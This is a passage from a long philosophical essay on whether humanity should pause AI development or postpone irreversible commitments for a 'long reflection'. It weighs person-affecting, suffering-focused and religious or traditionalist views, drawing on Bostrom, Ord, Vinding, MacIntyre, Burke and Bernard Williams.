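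In these models, waiting has value only if it improves the prospects of people now alive. If humanity used a pause to discover that its plans for other galaxies were monstrous, the discovery would have no value unless it also helped some of those people. However, people who expect to live for 1,400 years have a selfish reason to care how society is organised in the year 3000. The assumption of such long lifespans makes delay very harmful, but it also gives people now alive a larger stake in reflecting well once the medicine has arrived.

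### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom sets aside future generations, digital minds and other matters he calls "arcane", and says that the analysis implies no particular policy recommendation on its own. Defending the paper in an online discussion, he added that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament" of plausible views.

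The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" because he thinks it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and disown it when somebody objects. This criticizes what Bostrom chose to publish but doesn't dispute his arithmetic. Two of Häggström's other objections are more substantial. He thinks most people would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, and would think the person offering it was mad. He also points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but he wants the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

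The complaint about preferences seems right. Many living people want humanity to continue after them, and a theory that serves living people should presumably count that wish. Bostrom acknowledges such preferences in a footnote but leaves them out of the models. He argues that concern for family roughly cancels out, because the young want their grandparents to live to see the cure and grandparents want the young to be safe. Concern for people not yet born favours caution, and no similar concern offsets it. Nobody could give informed consent without a great deal of public argument first, so Häggström's consent condition would itself require some moral deliberation before a launch.

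The models also treat death as the worst thing that can happen, which will not satisfy anyone who fears futures worse than extinction.

### When the unborn count

Bostrom came to almost the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which takes an impersonal view, on which possible future people count too. Delay gives a utilitarian a reason to hurry, because the energy of other stars supports no one while humanity stays on Earth. But the loss from delay is a tiny fraction of a future that could last for billions of years, all of which would be lost to extinction. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

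In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) estimates that each year's delay brings a relative loss of about one part in five billion, because space is expanding. The region that light leaving Earth today could ever reach has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is roughly 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or about three galaxies. At this rate, 10,000 years of reflection would lose two millionths of everything within reach. If that reflection raised the expected value of the future by 0.001%, the gain would be five times the loss.

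Lost galaxies are therefore a poor reason to hurry, and danger during the wait is a better one. If a reflecting civilisation faced a 0.01% risk of extinction per century, its risk over 10,000 years would be about 1%, which is some 5,000 times as large as the loss of resources. On an impersonal view, whether to wait depends almost entirely on how safe waiting would be.

People who prioritize growth may worry that a pause sets back every later year. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* examines the reverse case, in which humanity brings all its progress forward by a year. As an invented example, suppose life is worth 1 unit this year, 2 next year and so on up to 100, when humanity ends. If an asteroid fixes the date of the end, skipping ahead loses the year worth 1 and adds a year worth 101. But if progress itself causes the end, perhaps because humanity eventually invents something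 deadly, skipping ahead loses the year worth 1 and adds nothing. In that case, a pause would be a small gain.

*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* adds that the value of such an advance does not grow with the length of humanity's future, while the value of preventing extinction does. The two can be comparable if value keeps rising exponentially until the end of humanity, but the paper calls this unlikely over such long periods. A growth-minded person who does expect it has a consistent reason to resist delay.

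### Could a long pause defeat its own purpose?

So far the only objection to waiting has been what it would sacrifice. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that a society could not hold off irreversible change for centuries without becoming much worse. Many small choices, made by people who influence one another, add up within a few decades to changes that would be very hard to undo. Such changes happen all the time without anyone deciding on them. Preventing them, he argues, would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

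The best reply is to narrow what has to wait. Ord asks only that humanity be confident enough about its broad aims before each bold step that could lock in much of the future. Fashions, family life and most laws could keep changing. This answers the complaint about intrusiveness fairly well, although some changes are harder to reverse than others, and somebody would have to decide which ones must wait. It doesn't answer the complaint about the veto, but the reflection could be set to end on a fixed date unless a large majority renewed it, like the provisional 20-year charter. A minority could then end the reflection but not prolong it. The risk is that it would end too early, when the side that expects to win a race wants it to.

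Felix Stocker objects that making humanity safe would itself require irreversible choices, and this objection is harder to answer. The EA Forum's entry mentions choices about global governance, space settlement and cognitive enhancement, which are the questions people were going to reflect on. For instance, a surveillance system strong enough to catch every maker of bioweapons might leave nobody free to discuss ideas openly.

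Ord partly agrees. He accepts that protecting humanity's future means locking in a few constraints, and suggests making them very difficult, but not impossible, to overturn, as many constitutions do. He also allows that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until the world is safe. These concessions undermine his sequence of safety first and reflection second, but they increase the need for reflection, since people would need to think about surveillance and world government before building either.

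Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, fears that stagnation would make people reason worse. In trade, engineering and even war, people who misunderstand the world suffer for it, and a stagnant society would lose that discipline. Without growth, one person's gain is another's loss, so people put their effort into political manoeuvring and use moral arguments to show that they deserve more. Larks cites Japan during its centuries of seclusion, which produced no great advance that Larks knows of, and universities, where careers depend more on the opinion of peers than they do in business.

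These examples are weak evidence, because success in war or trade depends on knowing what works, which may have little to do with what is right. Larks answers that practical work trains habits of careful thought that people can then apply to ethics. This answer has some merit, but it is an objection only to reflection without growth, which few defenders of reflection need to insist on. Larks would be content with reflection alongside growth and expansion into space.

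If a long reflection delayed only settlement beyond the solar system, the economy could still grow a great deal. The sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. At 3% growth a year, energy use would take about a thousand years to reach that limit. Under the explosive growth that MacAskill worries about, with the economy doubling every six months, it would take 22 years (44 doublings) if energy use kept pace with the economy. A long reflection could therefore conflict with growth quite soon.

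### Delaying AI, its benefits or only commitments

Someone who says humanity should wait may want to delay advanced AI itself, or to delay its benefits, such as new medicines, until society has decided how to use them. Or they may want to postpone only irreversible commitments, such as permanent ownership of other galaxies. The objections to waiting apply more strongly to some of these proposals than to others.

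| Objection | Delaying AI | Delaying its benefits | Delaying only irreversible commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die waiting for cures | Strong, unless medicine advances without it | Strong | Weak |
| Present victims go on suffering | Strong if AI would help them | Strong | Weak |
| Stagnation harms growth and reasoning | Moderate | Strong | Weak until growth needs other stars |
| Galaxies recede out of reach | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak |
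| Enforcement needs an intrusive government | Strong if the delay is long and worldwide | Strong | Depends on how many choices must wait |
| Safety already requires irreversible choices | Moderate | Weak | Strong |

The 62 million deaths a year are most directly a reason not to withhold medicine. They are a reason not to delay AI only as far as the medicine depends on it. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would lose about as many lives as waiting less than 10 years does now. The deaths are hardly a reason to reject a provisional charter for space, because hospitals could still use every cure from the first day. *For A Deep Reflection* defends roughly this modest proposal, in which only decisions of cosmic importance have to wait.

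The categories overlap, however. A cure for ageing is the main benefit in Bostrom's calculation, but it would be hard to take back, and it might keep dictators and old moral opinions in place for centuries. A cautious traditionalist could reasonably call it an irreversible commitment and ask for more thought. Someone with a person-affecting view would see that delay as leaving millions of patients to die. Delaying commitments also means delaying AI if the AI is a superintelligence that humans could never switch off, because launching it would be an irreversible commitment.

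On a person-affecting view, the modest proposal sacrifices little, but that isn't enough to make it good. A better charter for distant galaxies counts as a benefit on that view only if people now alive will live to see the difference or care about it today.

### Whether fast reasoning would make waiting cheap

AI systems that reasoned 10,000 times as fast as people could get through 10,000 years of argument in one year. Even if all medical progress had to stop in the meantime, 62 million people would die at the present death rate, instead of 620 billion over 10,000 years. Some people who study the long reflection now seriously consider that it might last only weeks.

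This cannot help much with a pause on AI development, because the pause would prevent the fastest reasoners from being built. It fits better with Bostrom's late pause, when a very capable system exists but its developers have not yet deployed it widely. They could use it under supervision to work on moral questions as well as safety, if they already trusted it enough to take its moral arguments seriously.

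*The Long (Self-)Correction* doubts that a shortage of thinking time is the main problem. It argues that humans are too flawed in several ways to handle extremely powerful technology. For example, they lack a workable moral framework. Correcting these flaws may take a long time and may never succeed. On this account, AI systems that sincerely helped people think would not be enough.

Some evidence about how to live also takes years to gather, however quickly an AI can analyse it. A community that tries a new way of raising children has to wait about 20 years for the first of them to grow up. People need time to absorb arguments too, particularly those against beliefs they have built their lives on. Anyone willing to accept an AI's conclusions could have them almost at once, as in Adelstein's handoff. If people must make the moral judgments themselves, as MacAskill wanted in 2018, the reflection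 will take years or generations, which is acceptable on a person-affecting view only if the medicine doesn't have to wait for it.

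## Suffering-focused views of a reflective civilization

A suffering-focused person has little reason to hurry to reach galaxies before they recede out of range, because on many such views a galaxy that stays empty forever is no loss. The same person can still think it urgent to help the people and animals who suffer today. Losing galaxies matters less to them than what humanity would do once it had finished reflecting, and how much suffering that would involve.

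The philosophers Knutsson and Vinding, who wrote an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, say its main concern is usually severe suffering, not discomfort. Many people who share this concern worry about "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. Such suffering could come from cruelty or war. It could also be a by-product of something people want, as animal suffering is on factory farms.

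### What more thought could prevent

A slower civilisation would have time to decide which minds it should create. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on intellectual progress, Tomasik worries about "suffering subroutines", parts of an AI system that might suffer while performing tasks for the whole system. He also wants society to become more humane before anyone builds conscious computer agents. His example is a company that markets a violent video game by promising conscious, lifelike enemies. A society could ban such games much more easily before an industry depended on them.

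Reflection can also redirect people who already want to help. In *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world* (2022), Vinding describes someone who first wants to reduce human poverty, then notices how many more animals suffer on factory farms, then realises that even more suffering occurs in the wild, and finally sees that future catastrophes might exceed all of these. One more consideration can reveal that a plan that looked good is harmful, so Vinding thinks altruists tend to act too soon. He recommends that someone with a 40-year career spend one year each studying values, causes and ways to help, or 7.5% of the career. By the same reasoning, people who hope to influence the next million years could spend a few years mainly working out what a good influence would be.

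Vinding's views changed through reflection. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), he writes that he used to be a classical utilitarian, aiming to maximise happiness minus suffering, and dismissed suffering-focused arguments out of hand. He had hardly thought about how bad suffering can get, and when he did, he reluctantly came to prioritise reducing extreme suffering above everything else. But this is only one person's history, and MacAskill, who has thought about the same questions, disagrees. In *What We Owe the Future*, he says that any argument that creating a miserable life is bad would also be a good argument that creating a flourishing life is good.

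Vinding wants more reflection, but he doubts that humanity could or should arrange a long reflection. He shares Hanson's worry about the restrictions it would require, and he expects civilisation to keep following its immediate interests. Even if it happened, malevolent people could hijack it. He therefore wants people to reflect now, and fears that efforts to bring about a long reflection would take resources from preventing the worst outcomes.

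*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* offers a reason for hope that doesn't depend on moral reflection. It argues that people are generally lazy, not evil, so they cause suffering only when it saves them trouble. The most efficient solutions don't seem to involve suffering, so better technology should phase it out. Growing meat without a chicken, for instance, avoids the need to feed a brain. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* points out that technology has so far enabled massive increases in suffering on Earth, even though it has plausibly raised the average quality of human life. Laziness also doesn't explain the suffering that people cause out of hatred.

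### What thoughtful people might still want

Thoughtful people often want to settle space. Tomasik notes that transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, recognise that planning ahead matters and care to some degree about future suffering. But they typically want to spread sentient life widely, which he expects to increase suffering massively. A civilisation that learned to think more like them might be more careful about suffering in each settlement but also build many more settlements.

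Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* describes the underlying disagreement. People who focus on the upside of the future think their opponents would too readily give up the existence of many happy beings just to prevent suffering, while people who focus on the downside think their opponents are too willing to leave others in extreme suffering for a supposedly greater good. Both camps include people who have thought about this for years, so it's hard to predict which one further thought would favour.

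Present public opinion is also a poor guide. In a survey by Caviola and colleagues (2022), participants thought on average that a population needed at least three happy people for every unhappy one to be better than no population. But in a pilot study, 172 people considered pushing a button to create a new world with some happy people and ten who generally suffer, and their median answer was 100 happy people for each sufferer. A difference in wording should not matter this much, which suggests that many people have no settled view for reflection to uncover.

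Even the stricter answer would allow a great deal of suffering. Vinding imagines a future population of 10³² in which 99.999999% of people are extremely happy. That is about 100 million happy people for each one who suffers, a million times the pilot study's median, yet 10²⁴ people would still be in extreme suffering.

Vinding also suspects that people overrate how good life is. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), he cites a pilot study by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who contacted students at random moments and asked whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average, they said no 72% of the time. Metzinger speculates that evolution favoured minds that use an optimistic life story to hide such facts from themselves. If everyone shares this bias, people could debate for centuries without anyone noticing it. The study is weak support, as Metzinger admits,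 and people can enjoy an experience without wanting to relive it.

If the bias is real, a society that reflected mainly through meditation might end up with different values from one that reflected mainly through argument. Vinding observes that traditions that pay close attention to direct experience, including some strands of Buddhism, have arrived at views much like tranquilism, which holds that no experience can be better than one free of suffering.

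Better reasoning could also make people more effective at carrying out plans that a suffering-focused person opposes. Tomasik imagines two Stone Age tribes, one that wants to leave the Earth untouched and one that wants to develop it. While both are ignorant, the first tribe gets its way by default. If both become wiser, the second may succeed in developing the Earth. But Tomasik adds that wiser tribes could also agree on modest development with safeguards for nature, instead of going to war as ignorant tribes might.

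### A wider moral circle may mean more suffering

A reflective society might well widen its moral circle, the set of beings whose interests it takes seriously. Anthis (2021), in *Moral Circle Expansion*, argues that altruists should make this a priority, because lack of moral consideration already seriously harms many sentient beings and could harm an astronomical number in the future. In an earlier essay, *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion*, Anthis tentatively ranked expanding the moral circle above reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction.

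A critic replied to *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* that wider concern among humans might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome from AI. Developers who care only about humans might still build a system that learns values well enough to avoid repeating their mistakes. This seems possible, but it depends on developers letting the system reach conclusions they dislike.

Vinding raises a different problem in *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* (2018). People who care about a kind of being often want more of them. As Tomasik notes, most people who care about wild animals want to preserve their habitats, partly because they don't think enough about how much the animals suffer there. People who care about digital minds might likewise want to create as many happy ones as possible, and settle space to do it, even if some of the minds would suffer. A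 society that ignored digital minds might make less effort to create them. But a narrow moral circle is risky too, because that society might also create trillions of them as tools without ever asking how they felt.

The number of beings who may matter can grow along with people's concern for them. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) points out that humans expand the moral circle in practice by creating new beings who have moral standing or might come to have it.

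Vinding compares two rules to show how much depends on the exchange rate between happiness and suffering. One forbids creating any instance of the worst suffering, no matter how much happiness is created in exchange. The other allows one day of it for every ten years of the most sublime happiness. If space can support 10³⁰ beings who each live 100 years, there will be 10³² years of life. Ten years is about 3,650 days, so the more permissive rule allows over 10²⁸ years of the worst suffering. If it required 10¹⁵ times as much happiness for each day of suffering, it would still allow more than 10 trillion years. Two societies could follow these two rules even if their moral circles were equally wide.

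Vinding still considers a wider moral circle quite beneficial in expectation, but he thinks that promoting concern for suffering is better and more reliable, and that doing both is best. People who care deeply about suffering but have a narrow moral circle would overlook most victims, while people with a wide circle but little special concern for suffering might accept enormous amounts of it for the sake of something good.

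### Reflecting when nothing is urgent

Gloor points out that people in a long reflection would lack morally urgent causes, because they would be safe and probably comfortable. Their decisions would still matter enormously, since they would determine what happened later, but nobody around them would need rescuing. Gloor thinks that unless they took steps to counteract this, they would be more likely to see themselves as keeping plans for utopia from going wrong than as fighting injustice or imminent danger.

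This could change the values they form. Gloor is a moral anti-realist and thinks that arguments alone often leave several defensible options. At some point people have to commit to one, and their experiences influence which one appeals to them. Someone who helps a person through serious hardship and finds it deeply fulfilling may build an altruistic identity around that experience. In a world with little hardship, fewer people would have such experiences. They would know about torture only from history, as people today know about the Black Death.

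An example in Vinding's book supports this worry. He asks readers to imagine walking past a house where someone is enduring torturous suffering, which the readers could relieve at no risk to themselves. Hardly anyone would think that something else mattered more at that moment. Vinding also cites the philosopher David Pearce, who says that an adequate theory of value should be as true in Auschwitz as in a philosopher's study. People in a long reflection would do all their thinking far from extreme suffering, as the philosopher in the study does.

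It isn't clear that a reflective society's comfort would make its judgment worse. In an emergency, people help whoever is in front of them and may forget victims who are far away or unlike themselves. Someone who values happiness more highly could also argue that nobody can weigh happiness fairly while witnessing intense suffering. Gloor says only that the effect could be for better or worse. A reflective society could try to correct for its comfort with survivors' testimony or simulated experiences, but a fully faithful simulation of torture would itself be torture.

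### When reflection makes settlement more likely

An invented example shows what a suffering-focused person would need from reflection. Suppose that without it humanity has a 50% chance of settling space, and that a settled future contains 10 units of suffering on average. Expected suffering is then 0.5 × 10 = 5 units. Now suppose that a reflective humanity is more peaceful and less likely to destroy itself, so that its chance of settling space is 90%. If S is the average suffering in a settled future after reflection, expected suffering falls only when

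0.9 × S < 5

that is, when S is below about 5.6. Reflection would have to cut the suffering in each settled future by 44% just to break even.

More generally, if the chance of settlement rises from p₀ to p₁, the cut must exceed 1 − p₀/p₁.

| Chance of settlement without reflection | With reflection | Cut in suffering per settled future needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 89% |
| 50% | 90% | 44% |
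| 80% | 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 40% | none (suffering could rise by 25%) |

Someone who thinks that humanity will almost certainly settle space anyway can therefore welcome reflection even if it improves people's values only slightly.

The example assumes that a future without settlement contains no suffering. But wild animals might go on suffering on Earth, and another civilisation might settle the same region of space. If an unsettled future contains 2 units of suffering, the total without reflection is 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. With reflection, unsettled futures contribute 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so S has to be below 5.8/0.9, or about 6.4, and the necessary cut drops to 36%.

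Settled futures can also differ greatly in how much suffering they contain, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that, without reflection, 90% of them would contain 1 unit of suffering and 10% would contain 91, for the original average of 10. If reflection halves the share of terrible futures and changes nothing else, the average falls to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 91 = 5.5, just enough to offset the greater chance of settlement. If reflection instead halves the suffering in the better futures, the average falls only to 9.55. In a case like this, preventing the worst futures matters far more than reducing suffering in the better ones.

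Humanity has never settled another star system, so both probabilities and the amounts of suffering are guesses. Transhumanists' opinions weakly suggest that people who think about the far future tend to favour settlement, but transhumanists may have become interested in the far future because space already appealed to them. The survey answers show which trade-offs people accept today, but those answers vary with the wording of the questions. The only evidence on the crucial figure, the reduction in suffering per settled future, is history and theory about whether later people will care.

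In *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, Vinding concludes that people shouldn't expect compassionate ideals to create a benevolent world eventually just because someone has presented them well. His example is Shantideva, a Buddhist writer who set out an ideal of universal compassion about 1,300 years ago. Centuries of violence against humans and animals followed. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) also rejects past moral progress as a reason to expect that people will converge on the right values. However, few of Shantideva's readers had the power to abolish much suffering, and none had the wealth or technology that a reflective civilisation would have.

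Jim Buhler offers a theoretical reason for pessimism in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* (2023). He imagines two groups competing to settle space. Both value pleasure, but only one objects to suffering. The group that objects has to spend time and resources making sure its projects don't cause too much suffering, while its rival can expand at once. Over time, groups that ignore suffering should therefore control more of space. Buhler calls this the "Upside-focused Colonist Curse".

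The careful group could try to expand first and worry about suffering later. Buhler thinks some of the work cannot wait, because programs used in the expansion might suffer and the group needs to prepare for conflicts before it meets its rivals. He is deeply uncertain how strong the effect would be. A commenter objected that religious people put a lot of effort into things other than survival and yet tend to have more children, so values that take effort away from survival can still spread.

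Like Tomasik's warning about selective reflection, Buhler's argument is an objection only to one group pausing while others race ahead. A suffering-focused person who expects a race without reflection therefore has a good reason to prefer reflection, even if they doubt they would persuade others.

### Disagreements and compromise

People with suffering-focused views disagree about what to do given this uncertainty. One aim of the Center on Long-Term Risk is to build the capacity of future people to prevent s-risks, which will help only if enough of those people want to use it. Vinding puts more weight on spreading concern for suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, finds moral problems with various measures to prevent extinction and to ensure that the future contains positive value. He contrasts them with low-risk ways of reducing personal disasters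 such as illness.

People with suffering-focused views also have reason to disagree with other altruists about when to address population ethics. Someone who expects good futures to outweigh bad ones can leave the subject to later generations, but those who fear that later generations will choose wrongly may want people to take a stand against the worst futures now. Vinding thinks that far too few altruists have asked whether anything can make up for extreme suffering, and suspects that they avoid the question because it seems too dark.

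In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding considers what to do if nobody can predict the long-term effects of their actions. He suggests cultivating virtues such as compassion and effectiveness in reducing suffering. If long-term effects are unpredictable, nobody can say whether a reflective civilisation would contain more or less suffering, but people can still try to be more compassionate while they reflect.

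Others look for goals that people with different values can share. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, searches for protective factors that societies could strengthen over time. He accepts that many people who give top priority to s-risks think nothing could make up for some kinds of suffering, but says people can value this work highly without sharing that belief.

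Many suffering-focused people value cooperation partly because they can't expect to get their way alone. Vinding (2020) points out in *Why altruists should be cooperative* that cooperation avoids the waste of a contest and could also win them help from most people, who would agree to prevent intense suffering if it required only a trivial sacrifice. This support may be weak, but so many people share it that Vinding sees it as a vast potential resource.

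Conflict may also cause the worst suffering. Vinding thinks hatred, polarisation and the desire for revenge may be among the main things that make deliberate cruelty on a huge scale more likely. Altruists who needlessly provoke their opponents could turn the beings they want to protect into targets. He accepts that cooperation has limits, for example when the other side is aggressive or altruists have become harmfully accommodating.

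In the settlement example, suppose suffering-focused people can't change the 90% chance of settlement. Without safeguards, expected suffering would be 0.9 × 10 = 9 units. If they could persuade the majority to adopt measures that cut suffering per settled future by 60%, expected suffering would fall to 3.6 units, less than the 5 expected without reflection. The majority might agree if the safeguards required little sacrifice. But anyone who thinks no amount of happiness can justify creating even one life of torment would find this bargain hard to accept, because it would mean supporting a future that might contain a great many such lives.

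## Religious, traditionalist and communitarian views of secular reflection

Someone who thinks no amount of happiness could justify creating one life of torment does not consider that view negotiable. Many religious believers hold a larger set of commitments the same way. Some thinkers who share none of their theology also distrust secular reflection, because they believe moral reasoning depends on traditions or customs that constant questioning weakens. These objections have different premises, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

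### Truths already given

On the simplest religious view, God has already told people what matters most. The Second Vatican Council's *Dei Verbum* (1965) teaches that no new public revelation will come before Christ returns, and Muslims hold that Muhammad was the last prophet. If a society spent a century asking whether idolatry or adultery is wrong, and was open to every answer, a believer who holds this view would see unfaithfulness rather than caution.

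In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made a similar point without appealing to scripture. On her view, willingness to consider an act can itself be a fault. She wrote that she did not want to argue with someone who really thinks it an open question whether to have an innocent person judicially executed, because "he shows a corrupt mind".

This believer is in the position of the person in the option-value example who already knows which future is better and so gains nothing by waiting. This won't persuade unbelievers, but it doesn't have to, because a claim that reflection is good on every moral view must also hold by the believer's standard.

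However, a believer can be certain that God has spoken without being certain of having understood. In 1864, Pope Pius IX's *Syllabus of Errors* condemned the idea that everyone is free to profess whatever religion reason leads them to think true. In 1965, the Second Vatican Council declared a right to religious freedom. Catholics who defend the change call it a development of doctrine, in which the Church came to understand better what it had already received. Anyone who accepts this account has a reason to want time for reflection, as long as the results are recognisable as interpretations of revelation.

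### Reasoning from inside a tradition

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre rejected the idea of a neutral standpoint for reflection. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argued that people learn what counts as a good reason from the tradition in which they are educated, so there are "rationalities rather than rationality" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*). He thought liberals were mistaken to believe they had left tradition behind. In his account, liberalism began as a rejection of tradition in the name of universal principles, but liberals never settled their debates about those principles, and liberalism became another tradition.

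If MacIntyre is right, the hope that better arguments will win over time is less neutral than it sounds, because somebody has to decide what makes an argument better. He also agreed with Thomas Aquinas that a person's ability to recognise first principles depends partly on their moral development, whereas Descartes and his successors thought any rational person could judge such principles. On Aquinas's view, a society could become far more intelligent and still reason badly about ethics because its people had bad characters.

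MacIntyre did not conclude that all traditions are equally good. A tradition can fall into what he called an epistemological crisis when it meets problems it cannot solve with its own resources. People resolve the crisis by finding an account that solves the problems and explains how they were so badly misled. Galileo did this for medieval physics by working on its unsolved questions, whereas Descartes claimed to doubt everything at once. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) applies the idea to religion. A believer who converts because another tradition can solve the crisis may be acting rationally, and a religion that overcomes its own crisis has justified its claims in that case.

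This is a good objection to presenting the long reflection as a neutral procedure, but it is hardly an objection to reflection itself, which every tradition needs in a crisis. A weakness of MacIntyre's account is that members of a tradition may never notice they are in crisis, because they judge this by their own standards. He thought that experience can refute a tradition but rarely does, and whole nations have held for centuries to doctrines that their opponents found irrational.

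### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Edmund Burke, the Anglo-Irish statesman, wrote *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) against people who wanted to rebuild a society from first principles. He thought that each person's private stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He defended prejudice, meaning settled opinion that people inherit instead of working out, because it supplies an answer at once in an emergency, when someone reasoning from scratch would hesitate.

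The British philosopher Michael Oakeshott explained how people could lose such knowledge by trying to state it. In *Rationalism in Politics* (1947), he distinguished technique, which can be written down as rules, from practical knowledge, which people learn by working alongside someone who has it. A cookery book, for example, is useful mainly to people who can already cook. In *The Tower of Babel* (1948), he compared moral upbringing to learning a native language, because someone with good moral habits acts well without consulting rules. He thought that when a society keeps asking people to state and defend their ideals, they get better at thinking about ideals but less sure how to act.

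The physician and bioethicist Leon Kass made the most contested claim of this kind in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He thought that repugnance sometimes expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He asked whether anyone could fully justify the horror people feel at incest between a father and a consenting daughter, or at eating human flesh, and whether failing to justify it would make the horror suspect. Kass conceded that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept things that once revolted them. But many white Americans once felt revulsion at interracial marriage, and telling a wise revulsion from a cruel one seems to require the sort of argument that Kass thought would fall short.

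The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives better evidence for Burke's view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter cassava can release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a clever newcomer who wanted a reason for every step would probably drop most of them and poison the family over many years.

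The cassava custom could be tested without relying on anyone's opinion, because families who prepared the roots badly fell ill. Customs about marriage and slavery lasted because they helped a group survive or kept its rulers in power, and neither reason makes a custom right, however old it is. For new questions, such as what rights digital minds should have, there is no inherited practice to follow. Burke's argument then supports going slowly and trying things on a small scale, which is close to what defenders of delay already want.

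### How reflection could destroy knowledge

Bernard Williams was not religious, but he reached a conclusion that many traditionalists would welcome. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he begins with "thick" ethical concepts, such as coward, lie, brutality and gratitude, which both describe and evaluate. "Chaste" is another. Calling a woman in a strict village chaste gives her neighbours a reason to treat her in certain ways. But the word also has to fit the facts, and a neighbour who learns of a secret affair will take it back. A. W. Moore's *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* makes the same point about infidelity, an accusation that fails if the accused person did not break any agreement.

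Bernard Williams doubts that a word like "chaste" can always be split into a neutral description, such as "has sex only within marriage", and a label of approval. The villagers might call a way of joking unchaste, or forgive a widow for something they condemn in a bride. An outsider would have to understand what they care about to predict their next judgment.

Suppose everyone in the village uses such concepts and nobody ever asks whether they should. Bernard Williams calls this a "hypertraditional" society and argues that its members can have moral knowledge. To know something, a person needs a true belief that isn't true by luck. Someone who sees a die land on six knows that it did, because if it had landed on four, they would have believed that instead. In much the same way, the villagers would judge their neighbours differently if the facts about them were different.

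An outsider who would never call anybody chaste can still accept that a villager spoke truly in calling someone chaste. Bernard Williams compares this to school slang. If only pupils may call a certain building "Weeds", a visitor can't properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but can agree that a pupil who says so is right.

Then somebody asks whether prizing chastity is a good way to live, compared with how other people live. The villagers' skill in applying the word "chaste" doesn't help them answer. They need very general concepts such as "right", and the facts don't guide the use of these as they guide the use of "chaste". Scientists might come to agree on an answer because it is true, but Bernard Williams sees no hope of this for ethical questions of this kind. Asking the question also tends to unsettle the concept of chastity. If the villagers stop using that concept, they lose the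 knowledge it gave them and gain no comparable knowledge. Williams therefore concludes that "in ethics, reflection can destroy knowledge."

Thinking about colour does not do this kind of damage. People who learn how light and the eye produce the experience of red still see red, and the explanation shows why colour vision is a useful guide to physical things. But an explanation of how the village came to value chastity, perhaps to settle disputes over inheritance, would not show that the village was right to value it.

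A moral realist can object to an earlier step in the argument. On what Bernard Williams calls the objectivist model, the villagers are trying to find the truth about values, and their judgments imply that chastity deserves the importance they give it. If it doesn't, they never had the knowledge, and reflection has only exposed a mistake. Williams rejects this model because he cannot see how reflective inquiry would track moral truth. He allows that a study of human nature might show one way of life to be best for human beings, which would give people one very general piece of moral knowledge, but he doubts that it will.

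Even if he is right, the loss isn't always regrettable. Slaveholders could reliably tell when a slave was being "insolent", and nobody should miss that skill. Bernard Williams also didn't urge people to stop reflecting, because he thought a society that had begun to reflect could not deliberately go back. But the argument is a problem for anyone who wants to judge reflection by its results, because the people judging afterwards will have lost the concept and may no longer feel what was lost.

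### Reflection with some things held fixed

Burke wrote that a state needs some means of change to preserve itself, and Oakeshott wanted a morality of habit to leave some room for self-criticism. Religious traditions also have old and demanding methods of reflection. These methods differ from the long reflection mostly in treating some questions as permanently settled.

Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, set out a method of discernment in his *Spiritual Exercises* (1548). A person facing a major decision prays over the options and notices which bring lasting peace and which bring agitation. Ignatius allows only options that are good or indifferent in themselves and that the Church permits. People may use the method to decide whether to marry or become a priest, but he regards both choices as permanent, so someone who has already made one has no further choice to make. He says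 that anyone who made it for bad reasons should repent and try to live well within it.

Natural-law reasoning, as Aquinas describes it in the *Summa Theologiae*, starts from principles that everyone can know, above all that people should do good and avoid evil. The conclusions become less certain as they get more detailed. For example, people should return what others have entrusted to them, but not if the owner wants it back to attack their country.

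In Islamic law, ijtihad is a qualified jurist's effort to reach a ruling on a question that the Quran and the reports of the Prophet's conduct don't settle. A jurist might reason by analogy from the ban on wine to a ban on a new drug. A well-known maxim rules out ijtihad where a text is clear, so the jurist can ask whether the drug is like wine but not whether wine should be banned.

Confucian self-cultivation requires commitment to humane conduct and the rituals that train people in it, but some details of ritual can change. In the *Analects*, Confucius accepts the new fashion for silk ceremonial caps because silk is more economical than linen. He rejects the new practice of bowing after going up to the hall instead of before, because he thinks it arrogant.

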